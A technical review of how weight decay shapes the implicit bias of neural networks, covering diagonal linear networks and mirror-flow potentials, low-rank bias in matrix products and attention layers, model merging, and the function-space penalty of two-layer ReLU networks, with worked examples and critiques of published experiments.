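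R′(b) = ½ arcsinh(2b/s)

R(b) = ½ b arcsinh(2b/s) − ¼√(4b² + s²)

where arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine. This potential is the hyperbolic entropy. The formula assumes that w starts at zero, and other starts add a term proportional to b.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues proved in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) that whenever the unpenalised flow fits the data, it ends at the interpolating solution that minimises the potential ΣR(bᵢ). In a network with many coefficients, the loss gradient with respect to b is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The gradient of the potential starts at zero and accumulates these loss gradients, so at the end of training it is also a weighted sum of the inputs. It is therefore perpendicular to every change in b that does not affect the training predictions. For a convex function, this is the condition for a minimum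 among the interpolating solutions.

When s is much larger than the coefficients, R(b) is close to b²/2s plus a constant, and the flow finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, as in the kernel regime. When s is much smaller,

R(b) ≈ ½|b|(ln(4|b|/s) − 1)

The logarithm of 1/s then dominates, so R is nearly proportional to |b|. The imbalance between the two factors thus sets the scale at which the bias changes from L2-like to L1-like.

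Other ways of writing the coefficients produce other potentials. Chou, Maly and Stöger (2023) show in *How to induce regularization in linear models* that if each coefficient is bᵢ = sign(zᵢ)|zᵢ|^(2/p), with p between 1 and 2, the flow from small initial weights approximately minimises the sum of the |bᵢ|^p.

### How decay changes the potential

Decay shrinks the imbalance m² − w² as e^(−2λt), and this turns out to be its entire effect on the potential. The sum and difference of the two parameters make this easy to see:

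d(m + w)/dt = −(g + λ)(m + w)

d(m − w)/dt = (g − λ)(m − w)

Let G(t) be the integral of g up to time t. If w starts at zero and m at m₀, the solutions are m₀e^(−G−λt) and m₀e^(G−λt). A quarter of the difference of their squares is mw, so

b = −½ s(t) sinh(2G), with s(t) = m₀² e^(−2λt)

Solving for G gives ½ arcsinh(2b/s(t)) = −G. This is the unpenalised formula with a shrinking s. Once s is small, the potential becomes

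R(b) ≈ λt|b| + ½|b|(ln(4|b|/m₀²) − 1)

The first term grows steadily with the accumulated decay, while the second stays as it was, so the bias moves towards L1.

In a numerical example with inputs (1, 2) and target 2, the interpolating solutions satisfy b₁ + 2b₂ = 2. Of these, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares and (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values. Both coefficients start with m = 1 and w = 0. Training uses weight decay of strength λ = 0.01 until time T, then follows the unpenalised flow until it fits the example. The table gives the endpoints and their test errors, measured as the squared distance from the true coefficients.

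| Decay off at T | s(T) | b₁ | b₂ | Test error if truth is (0, 1) | Test error if truth is (0.4, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.342 | 0.829 | 0.146 | 0.004 |
| 115 | 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.926 | 0.027 | 0.079 |
| 230 | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.975 | 0.003 | 0.154 |
| 345 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.992 | 0.0003 | 0.185 |

Longer decay helps if only the second input matters and hurts if both do.

If weight decay stays on permanently, the flow converges to the lasso solution, (0, 0.9975). The first coefficient is exactly zero, but the network's output is slightly too small. Switching decay off removes this shrinkage but leaves a small error in the first coefficient.

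### Sparsity without decay

Unpenalised flow can also find sparse solutions, but only from small initial weights. Woodworth and colleagues write each coefficient as u² − v² and start every parameter at α. This is the product model in rotated coordinates, with u = (m + w)/2, v = (m − w)/2 and s = 4α². Decay for a time T changes the potential in the same way as multiplying all the initial weights by e^(−λT), so unpenalised flow from m = 0.032 also ends at the solution in the last row of the table.

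The initial weights may have to be extremely small. Woodworth and colleagues show that the initial scale α must be at most d raised to a power of order −1/ε, where d is the number of inputs, for the potential to match the L1 norm to within a relative error ε on every coefficient vector of length one. Decay shrinks the scale exponentially, so the accumulated decay λT needs to grow only in proportion to (ln d)/ε.

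The difference matters in sparse regression, where most of the true coefficients are zero and the minimum-L1 solution generalises from far fewer examples than the minimum-L2 one. In simulations, the largest α that still gave low test error became extremely small as the sample size approached the minimum that the L1 solution needs, but a few more examples allowed a much larger α.

Small initial weights start training near zero, a saddle point of the loss that takes time to leave. Boursier and colleagues say that reaching the sparse solution this way requires longer training. In the two-coefficient example, however, unpenalised flow from m = 0.032 fits the data by about t = 2, which is longer than it takes from m = 1 but far shorter than the 345 time units that weight decay takes. Weight decay is slower here, but it works from initial weights of ordinary size.

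*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the path of gradient flow in the limit as the initial weights go to zero. The coefficients stay at zero and then become active in sudden jumps, and they can become inactive again before the flow reaches the minimum-L1 solution. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) relates the whole trajectory to the lasso solutions as the penalty decreases, with training time acting as the inverse of the penalty. The relation is exact if the lasso solutions satisfy a monotonicity condition, and approximate otherwise.

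The formula for G shows how this implicit penalty combines with weight decay. In the lasso with penalty κ, the loss gradient has size κ for every non-zero coefficient and at most κ for the rest. In the diagonal network, the time-averaged gradient G/t roughly satisfies the same condition with

κ ≈ λ + ln(1/m₀²)/(2t)

when m₀ is small. Without decay this effective penalty falls towards zero as training continues. With decay it falls towards λ.

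### Three effects and one theorem

Jacobs and colleagues extend this analysis to a wider class of models and penalties. Their main theorem states that gradient flow with a penalty is a mirror flow whose potential changes with time. The potential depends on the initial weights, the form of the model and the integral of the penalty's strength over time, but not on the loss or the data.

Their theorem on switching decay off follows from the argument above. If decay stops at time T and the flow later converges to an interpolating solution, that solution minimises the potential at time T among all interpolating solutions. The theorem assumes convergence, which a separate result guarantees for convex losses under further assumptions on the potential.

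They describe three effects of the penalty. The change in the type of bias is the move from L2 to L1. The change in position concerns the minimum of the potential, which lies at the initial coefficients when training starts. In the product model, decay moves it to m₀w₀e^(−2λt), so the flow gradually loses its preference for solutions near its starting point. (Their printed potential for the product model has the constants of the u² − v² model, which does not affect these conclusions.)

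The case for the third effect, range shrinking, is less convincing. Jacobs and colleagues consider coefficients of the form u^(2k) − v^(2k) with the penalty u^(2k) + v^(2k), which is ordinary weight decay only for k = 1. They conclude that for larger k the penalty narrows the range of coefficients that the flow can reach, but their formula appears to have a sign reversed. For k = 2, solving the flow shows that 1/u² + 1/v² grows at the rate 16λ, but u⁴ − v⁴ can still be any real number for any value of this sum. In their experiment on coding images of faces, the size of the coefficients stopped changing sooner for larger k, but this would also happen if the coefficients responded more slowly.

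### The commuting condition

The theorem requires that the penalty and the model commute. This means that following the gradient of a coefficient for some time and then the gradient of the penalty leads to the same point as following them in the opposite order. In the product model, the gradient of mw is (w, m), so halving both parameters also halves the gradient. Following this gradient for some time and then halving the parameters therefore leads to the same point as halving them first and then following the gradient for the same time.

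With three factors, the order of the gradient step and weight decay matters. The gradient of a triple product consists of products of two parameters, so halving all the parameters cuts it to a quarter. A gradient step taken before the halving is only cut in half, so it changes the final parameters twice as much as a step taken after. For K factors, Jacobs and colleagues calculate that the difference between the two orders is proportional to 4 − 2K, which is zero only for K = 2.

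The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A change of variables shows that the switch-off result also holds for deeper products. Let φ = e^(λt)θ. Then φ follows the unpenalised flow, except that the loss gradient at time t is multiplied by e^(−(K−2)λt). The rescaled gradients are still sums of training inputs, so the argument about the endpoint still holds. If the flow fits the data after decay stops at T, it ends where the unpenalised flow would end if its initial weights were e^(−λT) times as large.

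Woodworth and colleagues prove that, at every depth, unpenalised flow from equal initial weights approaches the minimum-L1 solution as those weights shrink to zero. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* extends Pesme and Flammarion's step-by-step description to deep networks and finds a bias towards a modified L1 norm. Weight decay in a network of depth K instead favours coefficients b with a small sum of |b|^(2/K). This describes the global minimum of the penalised loss, but the flow may settle at another local minimum.

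A small experiment by Jacobs and colleagues supports this. They trained on 40 examples with 100 inputs, of which 5 mattered, and used decay only for the first half of training. With two factors, stronger decay brought the final solution closer to the true one. With three factors, λ = 0.1 had a similar benefit but λ = 1 did not. Jacobs and colleagues attribute this failure to range shrinking and rule out a collapse to zero because the first coefficient, whose true value was 1, ended at 1.58. But other coefficients may have collapsed. If the data did not keep a coefficient away from zero, its parameters would have shrunk by a factor of e^100 or more by the time decay stopped, and with three factors it would take a time of about that order to grow back. Xu, Yang and colleagues prove a related failure for a single parameter raised to an odd power of three or more, where gradient descent from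 −1 towards a target of 1 never gets past zero.

### Switching decay off in practice

The main test by Jacobs and colleagues is matrix sensing, the recovery of an unknown matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. The true matrix had rank 5, and the model was UUᵀ, whose eigenvalues behave much like the coefficients of a diagonal network. The team trained the model for 5,000 steps with λ = 0, 0.01 or 0.02, and in another run started with λ = 0.02 and set it to zero halfway. The switch-off time is 625 in the paper's text but 675 in a figure caption. The correct value is 625, because the appendix specifies 2,500 steps of size 0.25.

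By then λt was 12.5, so decay had reduced the scale of the potential by a factor of e^25, or about 70 billion. All runs reached a training error below 0.01, but only the run that switched off decay also brought the squared error of the recovered matrix below 0.01. Constant decay at λ = 0.01 applied the same total decay but recovered the matrix less accurately because it was still shrinking the solution at the end.

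A control shows that removing the shrinkage isn't enough. Jacobs and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain linear model and an explicit L1 penalty. When they switched off the penalty, the model moved towards the minimum-L2 solution because its geometry had not changed. The experiment supports the mechanism well, but their theorem for matrices assumes that the measurement matrices commute, and random matrices generally don't.

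They also fine-tuned two pretrained transformers. The first was a small vision transformer, an image classifier. Its relevant product is that of the query and key matrices, which determine how parts of an image influence one another. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs and stopped decay after 150. The second was the language model GPT-2, which they trained with low-rank adapters. These keep the original weights fixed and add a trained product of two thin matrices to them. They trained it on Shakespeare's text for 500 steps, with decay on for the first 200. The table compares each schedule with constant decay at full and half strength.

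| Model and measure | λ | Constant λ | Switched off | Constant λ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 0.2 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 71.8 |
| | 0.02 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 0.2 | 52.4 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| | 0.02 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-2, validation loss | 1.0 | 3.44 | 3.42 | 3.43 |
| | 0.2 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.42 |

Switching decay off did better than both alternatives in every row, but these comparisons are weaker evidence for the theory than the matrix sensing results. The vision experiments include no run without decay, and accuracy under constant decay rises as λ falls, so the gains may come largely from having less decay at the end. The best ImageNet result beats constant decay at half strength by only 0.2 percentage points. For GPT-2, even with the tenfold amplification by momentum, λt reached only about 0.4 at λ =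 1 and 0.08 at λ = 0.2. The scale of the potential would then fall to about 45 and 85 per cent of its initial value, respectively, which is too little to change the bias much.

*Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025) builds on this geometry to derive an optimiser that biases ordinary weights towards sparsity in a similar way, without splitting each weight into a product.

Temporary decay can also have lasting effects for a different reason. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained language models with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a roughly fixed size. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they used a decay strength of 0.15 for the first 44 per cent of training. When they removed the decay, the validation loss was 0.26 higher than in a run without decay. After 73 per cent of training, the loss fell below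 that of the run without decay. It finished 0.0275 lower, and was also lower than with the best constant decay they had tried.

Arefin and colleagues think early decay helps because it leaves smaller weights, so updates of the same size change the weights by a larger proportion long after decay has stopped. To test this, they held the weight norms of a smaller model fixed and replayed the relative step sizes recorded with and without early decay. The replay reproduced the advantage, with a loss difference of about 0.022, compared with 0.017 in the original runs. Most of the replayed difference came from the steps after decay had ended. This mechanism depends on finite steps of a controlled size, so it has no counterpart in gradient flow. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, applying decay during the first 10 per cent of training improved the final loss, while applying it at the same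 strength and for the same length of time from the 60 per cent point made the loss worse. In the diagonal network, by contrast, the potential after decay is switched off depends only on the total decay, regardless of when it was applied.

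## Matrix factorisation, attention layers and low rank

When a model multiplies two trained numbers, weight decay acts as a penalty on the absolute value of their product. When it multiplies two trained matrices, the singular values of the product correspond to the coefficients of a diagonal network. Weight decay pushes small singular values towards zero, which favours products of low rank. The attention layers of language models contain such products, so weight decay favours low rank there too.

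### The nuclear norm

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows in it. Any matrix W is a sum of the form

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the uᵢ are perpendicular vectors of length one, the vᵢ are too, and the singular values sᵢ are positive. Each term has rank one, and the rank of W is the number of terms. The nuclear norm, N(W), is the sum of the singular values. A penalty on it tends to set some of them exactly to zero, just as the lasso does with coefficients.

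Weight decay on two factors A and B penalises the nuclear norm of their product because

N(ABᵀ) ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. To prove the first inequality, let U and V have the uᵢ and vᵢ of the product as their columns. The nuclear norm is then the trace of UᵀABᵀV, which is the inner product of UᵀA and VᵀB, and an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Both inequalities become equalities if A has the columns √sᵢuᵢ and B has the columns √sᵢvᵢ. The smallest weight-decay penalty that can produce W is therefore λN(W). With L factors it is (λL/2) Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/L), the same formula as for the coefficients of a deep diagonal network.

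Suppose three entries of a 2×2 matrix are known to be 1 and the fourth, z, is unknown. Ridge regression on the entries would fill in z = 0. The nuclear norm is √((z − 1)² + 4) for z ≤ 1 and 1 + z for z > 1. Minimising it instead gives z = 1, which makes the two rows equal and the matrix rank one.

Minimising the nuclear norm doesn't always give the matrix of lowest rank. If a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 in the top left corner, 2 in the two neighbouring positions and an unknown entry z in the last, the rank-one completion is z = 4, with a nuclear norm of 5. The smallest nuclear norm is 4, at z = 1, where the matrix has singular values 3 and 1. With three factors, the penalty depends on the sum of sᵢ^(2/3) over the singular values sᵢ, which is 3.08 at z = 1 and reaches its minimum of 2.92 at z = 4. A deeper factorisation therefore favours low rank more strongly.

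### How small singular values disappear

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that the correspondence also holds for local minima, and credit Wang and Jacot with a similar result from 2023. A pair of factors is a local minimum of the loss plus weight decay exactly when AᵀA = BᵀB and their product is a local minimum of the loss plus λN(W) among matrices of the rank that the factors allow. Therefore, if the loss is convex in W and the factors are large enough to produce any matrix, every local minimum is global.

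Before training reaches a minimum, the two penalties differ, and the difference depends on the imbalance AᵀA − BᵀB. Without decay this imbalance stays constant, as in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021), and with decay it shrinks as e^(−2λt). Kobayashi and colleagues bound the difference between the penalties by the square root of the imbalance, times a factor that depends on the size of A and B. The difference therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt) if the factors stay bounded. In the product model started from (2, 0.5) with λ = 0.01, half the sum of squares exceeds the absolute value of the product by 1.125 at the start and by 0.03 at t = 100.

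Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the low-rank pressure sets in very early in training. It does set in long before the weights stop moving, but it is not early relative to the slow drift, since both take a time of order 1/λ. With a step size of 0.0005 and λ = 0.1, the imbalance between the factors takes about 10,000 steps to fall by a factor of e. If the factors start out balanced, the pressure is present from the start.

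They extend the argument to momentum with noisy gradients, where the imbalance decays only to a floor. The bound they state for this floor shrinks with the step size, but integrating their equation gives a bound without the step-size factor. Their measurements are therefore better evidence for those settings than their proof.

To see what happens to individual singular values, take a two-layer linear network with the loss ½‖ABᵀ − S‖², where S is a target matrix with singular values s. If the factors are balanced and already line up with the target, each singular value u of the product follows its own equation:

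du/dt = 2u(s − λ − u)

If s is greater than λ, u settles at s − λ. If s is smaller, u decays to zero. Without the factorisation, decay would multiply every singular value by 1/(1 + λ) and the rank would not change. For λ = 0.4 the endpoints are:

| Singular value of the target | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Single matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

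Kobayashi and colleagues ran gradient descent on a target with these five singular values. As predicted, each value fell linearly as λ increased, until it reached zero.

The zeros belong to the limit of infinite time. Stack A on top of B to form one tall matrix. For any loss that depends only on ABᵀ, the flow changes this stack only by multiplying it from the left, by

dA/dt = −GB − λA, dB/dt = −GᵀA − λB

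where G is the gradient with respect to the product. A flow of this kind cannot change the rank of the stack in finite time. Low rank in a trained network therefore means that many singular values are small, and anyone who measures it has to choose a threshold.

### Filling in a matrix

Boursier and colleagues tested this on matrix completion. They generated a random 20×20 matrix of rank 3, revealed half its entries, and trained a product UVᵀ to match them. Each factor was 20×10 and started with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1. They used λ = 10⁻³ and ran ten million steps of size 0.01, which corresponds to t = 100,000.

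The training loss was close to zero by t ≈ 1. At that point the product had large singular values, and it fitted the visible entries but predicted the hidden ones badly. From about t = 100, all but three of the singular values began to decay, while the remaining three moved towards those of the true matrix. By about t = 10,000 the product matched the true matrix, including the hidden entries.

Counting degrees of freedom explains why the first solution was poor and the last one good. A 20×20 matrix of rank r has r(40 − r) degrees of freedom, which is 300 for rank 10 and 111 for rank 3. The 200 visible entries are therefore too few to determine a rank-10 matrix but more than enough for a rank-3 one. The timing also fits, because a singular value that the loss did not affect would shrink as e^(−2λt), losing 18 per cent by t = 100 and nearly everything by t = 10,000.

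The run shows the effect clearly on a favourable task, since the true matrix was built to have low rank and its entries had no noise. With constant decay, the three remaining singular values also end slightly too small. Jacobs and colleagues removed that shrinkage in matrix sensing by switching decay off partway through training.

Boursier and colleagues' two-phase theorem does not fully cover the run. The reason is easiest to see in a symmetric version, where the model is WWᵀ and W is square. The loss gradient is then a matrix R times W, where R depends on the prediction errors. If W is invertible, the gradient can vanish only when R = 0, and they prove that the invertible stationary points form a smooth manifold. If W is singular, the gradient can vanish even when R is not zero, so other sets of stationary points can meet the manifold there. A low-rank solution requires a singular W, so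 the drift heads for one of the singular endpoints that the theorem does not cover. The run also fails the proof's requirement that W be square, because rewriting it in symmetric form gives a W with 40 rows and only 10 columns.

### Deep networks at rest

For networks with many layers, most proofs concern the point where training stops instead of the path. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, study classifiers with a single output and K layers of weights, trained on the logistic loss. At a stationary point the gradient and the decay cancel:

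λθ = −∇L(θ)

Alignment here means that the weights point in the direction of the negative gradient. Given alignment, several properties that other researchers derived for unpenalised gradient flow follow in a few lines of algebra.

One is that all layers have the same norm. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer W_k by a number multiplies the output f by the same number, so the inner product of W_k with the gradient of f is f itself. Taking the inner product of the alignment equation with W_k gives

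λ‖W_k‖² = −(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(yᵢf(xᵢ)) yᵢf(xᵢ)

where ℓ is the logistic loss and yᵢ is 1 or −1. The right-hand side does not depend on k. This is the state towards which the decaying imbalance between neighbouring layers leads.

Every weight matrix in a deep linear network with one output also has rank one at a non-zero stationary point. The gradient with respect to a middle layer has rank one because it is a column vector, which comes from the layers above, times a row vector, which comes from the data and the layers below. Alignment makes the weight matrix proportional to this gradient. With ten outputs, the same argument allows rank ten. Even with one output, the result reveals little about what the network learns, because the network computes θ·x for some vector θ, and rank-one weight matrices can represent any such function.

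In a ReLU network, different examples switch on different units, so the gradient is a sum of many rank-one matrices and the argument fails. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori instead bound the ratio ‖W‖₂/‖W‖, where ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and 1/√r for a matrix with r equal singular values. Its inverse is what they call the stable rank, although many papers use the square. The version they published in 2026, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori's *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, replaces the exponent in the preprint and gives, for ReLU networks,

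(1/K) Σₖ ‖W_k‖₂/‖W_k‖ ≥ √λ / L(θ)^(1/4 + 1/(2K))

The proof uses the fact that the output cannot exceed the product of the layers' largest singular values, while the equal-norm result relates the output to the layers' overall size.

The bound is weak at ordinary settings. With three layers, λ = 0.001 and a training loss of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.08. In a network with one output, the average over three layers is at least 1/3 regardless of training, because the last layer is a vector, whose ratio is always 1. A matrix can also have a low stable rank and still be full rank. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of size 1 has a stable rank of 1.4 and a rank of 100.

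Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained small networks, with two hidden layers of ten units, on 1,000 random inputs labelled by a rapidly varying function. The average ratio rose with λ, even when the networks misclassified many of their training examples. They also measured pretrained language models, including Phi-2 with 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. Stable ranks were far below the matrix dimensions. The combined query, key and value matrices had norms similar to those of the feed-forward layers, but the attention output matrices had quite different norms, a difference they could not explain. There are no versions of these models trained without weight decay for comparison, so the low stable ranks cannot be attributed to it. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, argues more broadly that the behaviour of singular values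 during training connects grokking, memorisation and regularisation.

### What gradient noise adds

Stochastic gradient descent keeps changing the weights slightly because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Galanti and colleagues (2022) bounded the rank of the weight matrices late in this kind of training. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, the Galanti result covers general architectures and any differentiable loss.

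In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has rank one, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Each step of decay multiplies all earlier updates by 1 − ηλ. An update fades to one per cent of its size after about 4.6/(ηλ) steps, so the weights are close to a sum of that many recent gradients, which has rank at most 4.6B/(ηλ). Smaller batches and stronger decay lower this limit. However, with B = 16, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the limit is over 700,000, which does not constrain a layer with 1,000 units. Noise and decay together can limit rank, but this argument can't by itself explain low rank at such settings.

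Wang and Jacot studied deep linear networks on matrix completion and found that gradient noise strengthens the bias that decay already creates. Their title describes one-way jumps from high to low rank. The one-way character follows from the flow of a single singular value with L equal factors a and target s:

da/dt = (s − a^L)a^(L−1) − λa

With two factors, a small a grows whenever s is greater than λ. With three factors, taking s = 1 and λ = 0.1, a grows only if it starts above about 0.1, and otherwise it shrinks to zero. Noise can push a singular value below that threshold. Once all its factors are near zero, the gradient and its noise are too small to bring it back. If fitting the data requires that singular value, this jump to lower rank is harmful.

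### Adding two networks together

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori connect low rank to model merging, which combines separately trained networks by doing arithmetic on their weights. They train two networks on different tasks, add the weight matrices, and ask when the resulting network can do both tasks.

The linear case contains most of the argument. Every gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so after k steps the weights are (1 − ηλ)^k θ(0) plus such a sum. Let x′ be an input from the other task, whose inner product with each training input is at most ε in size. Then

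|θ(k)·x′| ≤ (1 − ηλ)^k |θ(0)·x′| + ε/λ

If the right-hand side is small, adding these weights to the other network hardly changes its prediction for x′. The first term comes from the initial weights. Without decay, their component orthogonal to the training inputs would remain and interfere with the other task. A similar bound holds for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, and for deep linear networks that start exactly balanced. The preprint also has a theorem for deep ReLU networks at stationary points, but the published abstract no longer lists that case.

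The second term limits how tight the bound can be. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori argue that near-orthogonal inputs are realistic because a space of 512 or more dimensions contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Random unit vectors in 512 dimensions typically have inner products of about 0.04. With λ = 10⁻⁴, ε/λ is then at least 400, far larger than any useful prediction. The bound is therefore useful only if the inputs are almost exactly orthogonal or the weight decay is much stronger.

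Their main experiment used exactly orthogonal tasks. The networks had 100 inputs and hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 ReLU units, and were trained for 100,000 steps with η = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴. By the end, the factor (1 − ηλ)^k was about 0.00005. The summed network reached nearly the same training loss on each task as the separate networks. The summed network performed poorly when the inputs were not orthogonal and the labels differed, or when decay was too weak. The team saw similar results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

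Stable ranks fell at about the time that merging began to work, and Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori see this as support for low rank as the cause. But the linear proof doesn't require low rank, only that each network's weights end up in the span of its own inputs, which may have many dimensions. Low rank makes it easier for two networks not to interfere with each other, but the essential condition is orthogonality. Zhang et al. (2026), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, describe another way that decay affects merging. They find that stronger decay, larger step sizes and smaller batches all change an effective noise scale, which predicts whether independently trained networks merge successfully.

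### Attention layers

An attention layer receives a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). For two tokens with vectors e and e′, it computes a score

eᵀW_KᵀW_Q e′

that determines how much information passes between them. The information itself passes through a second product, PW_V. Here W_K, W_Q and W_V are the key, query and value matrices, and P projects the result back to the original dimension. A layer has several such sets of matrices, or heads.

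In this basic design, the loss depends on W_K and W_Q only through W_KᵀW_Q, and on P and W_V only through PW_V. The nuclear-norm identity therefore applies to each product, regardless of the rest of the network. Many language models also rotate queries and keys according to the tokens' positions. The loss then depends on more than W_KᵀW_Q, and the exact balance law no longer covers all of the imbalance between W_K and W_Q.

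Practical training also departs from the theory by using AdamW, the version of Adam with decoupled decay. Kobayashi and colleagues derive an equivalence with an L2 penalty only under simplifying assumptions, so they tested the prediction directly. They measured rank as the share of singular values, starting from the largest, needed to reach 95 per cent of the sum. On a small memory task, a two-layer transformer became more balanced over time, faster with stronger decay, and its rank fell as decay increased. They varied decay only on the attention layers, to separate its effect from that of decay elsewhere. Rank also fell with stronger decay in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and a language model with 125 million parameters.

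The team also used the language-model runs to test whether lower rank helps. They trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, with separate decay strengths for the attention and feed-forward layers. The table gives some of the results as perplexity, a measure of prediction error on test text (lower is better).

| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
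|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Kobayashi and colleagues found that some attention decay helped, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.25 worsened perplexity by 0.03 to 0.12 across all the feed-forward settings they tried. They read this as a sign that too much pressure towards low rank does damage. The evidence is real but slight, since even the strongest attention decay did about as well as none. Feed-forward decay mattered more, improving perplexity by 0.36 to 0.44 when raised from 0 to 0.25. Decay also changes the size of the weights and the relative size of each update, so these runs do not show that rank itself caused the loss in performance. Kobayashi and colleagues also cite Sharma and colleagues (2023), who lowered the rank of matrices in language models after training. This mostly hurt performance when applied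 to attention matrices, but could improve reasoning when applied to feed-forward ones.

Kobayashi and colleagues then looked for the effect in LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The rows of its query and key matrices had nearly equal norms, and in every head the nuclear norm of the product was close to half the sum of squares. They take this as a sign that decay had pushed the product towards low rank during training. This is weak evidence, because random initial weights already have these properties. Two independent Gaussian matrices with 128 rows and 4,096 columns, the size of one head in that model, have nearly perpendicular rows of nearly equal length. Their product's nuclear norm is within about one per cent of half their sum of squares, although the product has the full rank of 128. Decay would produce the balance seen in LLaMA 2, but training without decay might also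 have preserved it from initialisation.

Later measurements suggest that the effect is small at standard settings. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the rank of both attention products again falls steadily as decay increases, but the matrices are still close to full rank at the default strength of 0.1, where Kobayashi and colleagues had seen a noticeable reduction. The rank of the query-key product falls by about half only at 1.0. The paper's main finding is that stronger decay in pretraining makes a model more adaptable in later training, and it proposes lower attention rank as a possible reason. If so, the same reduction in rank could slightly worsen a model's predictions after pretraining and still leave it easier to fine-tune.

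## Two-layer ReLU networks

A two-layer ReLU network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and a linear output. It is simple enough that the penalty on its weights translates exactly into a penalty on the function it computes. With a single input, weight decay favours functions whose slope changes as little as possible in total. Whether gradient flow reaches the best such function depends on the number of units and the size of the initial weights.

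### What each unit costs

With m units, the network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c

where vⱼ is the output weight of unit j, wⱼ is its vector of input weights and bⱼ is its bias. Since rescaling a unit does not change the function, the smallest penalty for a unit without a bias is λ|v|·‖w‖. Its cost, leaving out the factor λ, is therefore the product of its incoming and outgoing norms. The flow approaches this minimum by itself, because decay removes the imbalance between the two norms.

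The sum of these products over the units acts like the L1 penalty in a diagonal network. *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) proves that a network needs no more units than training examples to reach the lowest possible penalised loss. The product form depends on the activation function. If each unit squared its ReLU output, the matching penalty would be ½(v² + ‖w‖⁴).

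### Total change of slope

When x is a single number, each unit adds one kink to the function, at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by v|w|. The size of this change is exactly the unit's contribution to the penalty, so the penalty equals the total amount by which the network's slope changes.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove that the smallest cost of a function f, if its biases are exempt from decay, is

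max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral is the total change of slope. The other expression matters for functions that are nearly straight. The line f(x) = x has no kink, but the network needs two units to represent it, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which gives a penalty of 2. If a function has enough kinks, its straight part adds nothing to the penalty, because a unit can be active to the left or right of the same kink, and the choice changes the function only by a straight line.

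Joining the data points with straight lines always achieves the smallest cost if the two end slopes are chosen well. Other functions can achieve it too, because a gradual bend has the same cost as a sharp one. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units on the same ten points, with λ = 10⁻⁵. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35, but their functions differed visibly between the points.

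With several inputs, each unit creates a crease along a plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), and the penalty adds up the strengths of the creases. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) gives an exact formula for this penalty using the Radon transform, which integrates a function over each such plane.

### Penalising the biases

If decay also covers the biases, each one acts as an extra input weight, and a unit costs |v|√(w² + b²). For a kink at x₀ the bias is −wx₀, so the cost is the change of slope times √(1 + x₀²). Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that the smallest cost of a function is then

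∫√(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

for a network that also has an unpenalised linear term.

The extra factor √(1 + x²) favours fewer kinks. Replacing two neighbouring kinks that bend the same way with a single kink at their weighted average position changes the function only between the two old positions, so it still fits the data if no training point lies there. The total change of slope stays the same, but the penalty is lower because √(1 + x²) is strictly convex.

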